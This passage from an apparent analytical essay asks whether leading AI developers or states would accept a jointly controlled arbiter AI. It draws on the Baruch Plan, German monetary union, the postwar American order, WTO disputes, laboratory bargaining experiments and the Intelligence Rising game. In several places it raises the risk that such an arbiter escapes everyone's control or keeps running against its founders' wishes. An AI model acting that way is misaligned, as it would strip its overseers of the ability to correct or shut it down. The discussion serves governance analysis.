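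Moral concern and commercial interest can support the same rule. Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists favoured bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers favoured them because they closed legal competitors. Shared limits on AI might similarly win support from worried researchers and from executives protecting a market. A jointly controlled arbiter would split that coalition, because it could rule against the leading company and enforce the ruling. An executive who wanted only to protect the company's position would have no reason to support it. A worried researcher might support it, but only if convinced that the arbiter was less dangerous than the AI race.

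## What strong parties have done when offered a shared enforcer

Nobody has offered a leading AI developer or state a jointly controlled arbiter AI, so there is no direct evidence of how one would respond. But strong states have faced similar choices on a smaller scale, and economists have studied simplified versions in laboratory experiments. None of these cases involved an enforcer that could have become more powerful than the parties that built it.

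### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its State Department asked a group of experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer how the world might control these weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the group's answer, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The experts thought inspections would not be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. This would have been a considerable sacrifice for the United States, because a collapse would have left its rivals much closer to it than they were in 1946.

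President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal, and Baruch made it much tougher. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, which no member of the Security Council could veto. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his plan, the Soviet Union would have to let its atomic resources be surveyed at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

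Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then withdrawn, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both first. The Soviet counterproposal, made five days after Baruch's speech, reversed the order. Every country would destroy its atomic weapons within three months and punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain.

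Even Baruch's version fell short of an arbiter. The authority he proposed would have controlled dangerous plants but had no forces of its own, so some government would still have had to decide to fight a violator. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann both thought the quarrel over the veto was irrelevant, since other countries could go to war with a violator whether or not the Security Council voted for it.

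Americans supported the offer for different reasons. Oppenheimer's group feared an arms race. Others wanted to satisfy a frightened public and expected the Soviet Union to take the blame for refusing. Baruch's team preferred no deal to further concessions because it thought the United States would stay ahead for decades. The United States also seemed to need the bomb to defend Europe, because its postwar army was much smaller.

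Baruch's team based its confidence on a bad estimate. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. Two of the government's senior science advisers had suggested in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but secrecy rules made it hard for them to challenge him. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one. A leading state that believed the lower estimate would have had a much stronger reason to make concessions.

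Joseph Stalin had his own reasons to refuse. After Hiroshima, he had committed his country to building a bomb, and foreign inspectors could have revealed the locations of his facilities, which the United States could then have attacked. The United States and its allies also dominated the UN, so he had little reason to expect fair treatment from a UN authority. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet counterproposal, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

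In December 1946, ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union both kept working on bombs throughout the talks, so the episode provides no evidence about whether a leading state would have complied.

A laggard may not be eager for a deal, although in Forethought's example the side with poor odds accepts almost any guaranteed share. Stalin was far behind, but he resisted a deal because he expected to catch up and thought a large conventional army would protect him until then. A laggard in AI might resist too if it does not believe the leader's advantage will be decisive.

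Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that agreement faced so many obstacles that better policymaking would probably not have secured it. They suggest that equal strength might have helped, because the two sides could then have made matching concessions. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas nobody can see a similar limit for AI. An AI leader might therefore be giving up more than Truman was. It would also have to worry that the arbiter might escape everyone's control. Nobody had that worry about the authority proposed in 1946, though the Soviets feared that the Americans would control it.

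### Germany and the euro

Germany is a better example of a strong party that signed. By the 1980s its central bank, the Bundesbank, effectively set interest rates for much of western Europe, because other governments had tied their currencies to the German mark. When the Bundesbank raised rates, they had to follow or let their currencies fall. Under the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, Germany gave this power to a European Central Bank (ECB). When the euro began in 1999, the president of the Bundesbank had one vote on the ECB's governing council, the same as the governor of Luxembourg's central bank.

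In return, Germany got a central bank built largely on its own model. The ECB is in Frankfurt, its main task is to keep prices stable, and governments may not give it orders or borrow from it directly. German exporters also no longer had to fear that France or Italy would undercut them by devaluing.

Scholars disagree about why Germany accepted monetary union. One popular explanation is that France demanded it in return for supporting German reunification. Chancellor Helmut Kohl did agree, a month after the Berlin Wall fell, to start treaty negotiations, but his government had supported work on a common currency since 1988. Andrew Moravcsik argued in *The Choice for Europe* (1998) that commercial interests mattered more, and that Germany got most of what it wanted because it had the least to lose by refusing. Joseph Grieco, whose formula for relative gains appeared earlier, suggested that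 weaker states wanted a voice in decisions that already bound them. That explains France's request for a shared bank better than Germany's agreement to it. Kohl himself described European integration as a question of war and peace.

Reunification probably affected the timing more than the basic decision. But in most of these accounts, Germany's neighbours had something it valued and could not take, such as diplomatic support or stable export markets. An AI leader is in a similar position if it needs chips or customers from other countries, but not if it expects that it will soon need nothing from them.

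Germany has mostly complied on monetary policy, even when outvoted. In 2012 the president of the Bundesbank was the only member of the ECB's council to oppose a plan to buy the bonds of troubled governments, and the ECB adopted the plan. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court objected to a different bond-buying programme, but the Bundesbank kept taking part after the ECB supplied further justification.

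Its record on government borrowing is worse. Germany had insisted on a Stability and Growth Pact, adopted in 1997, to stop other countries from running up debts. Countries in the euro were supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, with fines of up to 0.5 percent of GDP for persistent offenders. Germany and France both broke the limit in 2002 and again in 2003. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to fines, but finance ministers had to approve this. Each country could vote on the other's case, though not on its own. The ministers suspended the procedure instead. The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension the following July, but it did not make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 governments loosened the rules.

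The same country therefore accepted the decisions of the ECB, which can change interest rates without any government's permission, but escaped the rules that its peers had to enforce. This supports giving an arbiter its own means of enforcement if the aim is to bind the strongest party. It also suggests that a strong party will prefer an agreement that requires a vote before an offence is punished. A reform in 2011 made it harder for governments to block fines, yet when Spain and Portugal missed their targets in 2016, the fines were set at zero.

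The ECB also shows how an enforcer can change after its founders have signed. Large purchases of government bonds became one of the bank's main tools, though many Germans had understood the Maastricht Treaty to rule them out. In 2014 the bank also took over supervision of the largest banks, at governments' request. Germany kept its army, its taxes and the practical ability to leave, though leaving would have been painful. If an arbiter AI drifted from its original purpose in the same way, the leader might be unable to leave.

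### The American order after 1945

The United States came out of the Second World War with an enormous economic lead, and then helped create the International Monetary Fund (IMF), NATO and a system of trade rules. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains this as a case of a strong state choosing to limit its own power. The winner of a great war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build an order they will accept. Ikenberry argues that the third option can serve the winner best because its lead is temporary. By limiting how it uses its power now, the winner gets willing cooperation and rules that may keep favouring it after others have recovered.

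Suppose domination would give a leader 80 percent of the gains from cooperation for ten years, then 40 percent for the next ten, after its rivals catch up. Its share would average 60 percent, so it would do better under rules that guaranteed it 65 percent throughout, even though it would get 15 percentage points less in each of the first ten years. If its lead were permanent, it would keep 80 percent by refusing the rules. Ikenberry's argument therefore fits an AI leader that expects others to catch up, but is a very poor fit for one that expects a decisive advantage.

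Realist critics doubt that the postwar institutions limited the United States much. John Mearsheimer argued in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power and have little effect of their own. In a 2001 review of Ikenberry's book, Randall Schweller gave more weight to the Soviet threat, which would have pushed the United States to treat its allies well with or without institutions.

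The terms of membership give the critics a good deal of support. The United States can veto any resolution of the UN Security Council. It has about a sixth of the votes in the IMF, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85 percent. The NATO treaty obliges each ally to help a member under attack, but lets each decide what help is necessary. When the promise to exchange dollars for gold became a burden in 1971, President Nixon ended it without consulting the IMF. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

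Ikenberry's defenders can reply that imperfect limits on a strong state still have value. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, and they did. When Hungary tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded. But giving up bases in an allied country is a much smaller concession than letting an enforcer overrule one's own government.

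After 1995, a country that lost a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) could no longer block the ruling, a change the United States had pushed for. When the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs in November 2003, the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs, and President George W. Bush lifted the American ones within weeks. But successive US administrations came to believe that the judges were exceeding their powers. The United States began blocking new appointments, and in December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges left to hear new appeals.

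A strong member can thus disable an enforcer without leaving it if the enforcer needs that member's cooperation to keep running. An arbiter AI would need electricity, replacement chips and probably updates, much as the WTO's Appellate Body needed new judges. If every party had to approve these, the leader could gradually disable the arbiter by withholding approval. An arbiter that could supply itself would avoid this problem, but no party could then shut it down if it malfunctioned. The WTO's founders did not face this choice, because the Appellate Body could not have kept operating against its members' wishes.

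### Choosing an enforcer in the laboratory

Experiments avoid most of the confusion in historical cases, but they also remove most of what makes the decision frightening. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) put people in groups of four and gave each person 20 points per round. In one version, each point contributed to a common pool earned every member 0.4 points. The group earned the most if everyone contributed all their points, but each person earned more by contributing none.

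Before each round, players could offer to join an organisation that would force its members to contribute all their points. It formed only if everyone who had offered to join then voted for it, and its members shared a fee of 2 points. Anyone who stayed out could still contribute nothing. If three players joined, each would earn about 23.3 points, while the outsider could earn 44. If all four joined, each would earn 31.5.

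Over 20 rounds, groups formed an organisation 43 percent of the time. In a second version, where each point contributed earned every player 0.65 points, the figure was 61 percent. Most of these organisations included all four players. In the first version, when only three players offered to join, they formed the organisation just 23 percent of the time. Players lost little by refusing, since groups with no organisation still contributed a little and earned about 22.5 points each. Even so, most players preferred no enforcer to one that left somebody free to exploit them.

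These refusals made it worthwhile to join. If three players in the first version wanted an organisation and the fourth was undecided, the average results suggest that the fourth would have earned about 28.7 points by joining and about 27.5 by staying out, because the others would probably have given up on the idea without it. If the other three had always gone ahead, the fourth would have earned 44 by staying out. Laggards that refuse to bind themselves without the leader may give the leader a similar reason to join, but only if it wants them bound.

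*The Detrimental Effect of Group Size on Institution Formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) reports that attempts to form an institution were about 45 percent more likely to fail in larger groups, partly because of the voting rule. An arbiter for two superpowers should therefore be easier to agree on than one that needs 20 signatures.

The players in the 2009 experiment had identical stakes. In *Institution Formation and Cooperation with Heterogeneous Agents*, Kube, Schaube and colleagues (2014) let two people in each group of three benefit more from the pool than the third. Each again had 20 points, and an enforcer needed all three votes. If it made everyone contribute all their points, the two who benefited more would earn 45 each and the third would earn 30. About 40 percent of those in the weaker position voted against this, although they would have earned only 20 if nobody had contributed.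 An alternative enforcer required the third person to contribute only 8 points, which gave everyone 36. More than 90 percent of all votes favoured it.

This result suggests that a leader who demands nearly everything may be refused. Under Forethought's formula, a leader with a 99 percent chance of winning needs 9,120 of the 10,000 units, and the laggard should gladly accept the rest. But people who turn down 30 points because others would get 45 might reject that split. However, the favoured players in this experiment had no better alternative than the third player did, so they could easily accept an equal split. A strong AI leader may do better by racing.

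In all these experiments the enforcer worked perfectly, because the software took away a member's choice. Members could not break out, and the enforcer could not turn on them. In the 2009 experiment each organisation lasted only one round, so a player who regretted joining could stay out the next time. The results are useful evidence of how people react to unequal terms, but poor evidence of whether anyone would accept a powerful enforcer permanently.

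### Bargaining with a rival that is about to grow stronger

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) tested the commitment problem directly. Player A proposed how to split a prize worth 1, and player B could accept or fight. A fight cost each player 0.2, and the winner took the whole prize in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning a fight was 30 percent in the first round and 70 percent in later rounds. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, δ.

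Fearon's theory predicts that B will reject every first offer if

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's early and later chances of winning and *c* is B's cost of fighting. With δ at 0.7, the left side is 0.19 and the right side only 0.018, so B should fight. With δ at 0.3, the left side is negative and a deal is possible.

Each version had 36 participants. Once they had some experience, they rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not. The difference is in the predicted direction but statistically weak. It was clearer among offers of at least half the prize, where the rates were 61 and 45 percent. Many of the rejections in the short game happened simply because the offers were too low. Player A needed to offer about 0.73 to satisfy B but offered 0.63 on average. In a separate experiment, McBride and Skaperdas (2009),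 *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

In Tingley's longer game, fighting at once is worth about 2.13 to B. The most that A can credibly offer is the whole prize in the first round plus whatever B could then get by threatening to fight later, which together are worth only 1.56. Tingley did not offer the players an enforcer, but if one could hold A to a fixed division for the rest of the game, both players would prefer any division that gave B between 64 and 76 percent to an immediate fight.

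Player A would accept those terms only because B can fight before A grows stronger. If A were sure of reaching the second round in peace, it could expect to take 76 percent of each later prize. A laggard that cannot credibly threaten the leader before the leader pulls too far ahead lacks this leverage, however good the enforcer is.

### Intelligence Rising

The exercise closest to the subject is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams play governments and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, usually divided into an American and a Chinese government and two technology companies. Teams could act openly or in secret, and the people running the game decided the outcomes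 using their own judgement and dice.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, and defection from these agreements was common. In some games the facilitator privately asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. Negotiations that began late and under time pressure usually failed.

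In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the front-runner from finishing. Almost every team about to deploy its most advanced AI got an explicit chance to delay for safety, and none took it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that agreements guaranteeing each state's independence were often necessary for a good outcome, because a state that expects to lose its independence may feel justified in attacking.

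These results are only suggestive, because they come mainly from the recollections of three facilitators who also helped design the game and write the paper. The facilitators had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to do so. Players also knew the game would end within hours, so they had less to lose by betraying others than a government that would have to live with the consequences. And no arbiter enforced the agreements they broke, so the games are better evidence that strong parties break weak agreements than that they would refuse or defeat a strong enforcer.
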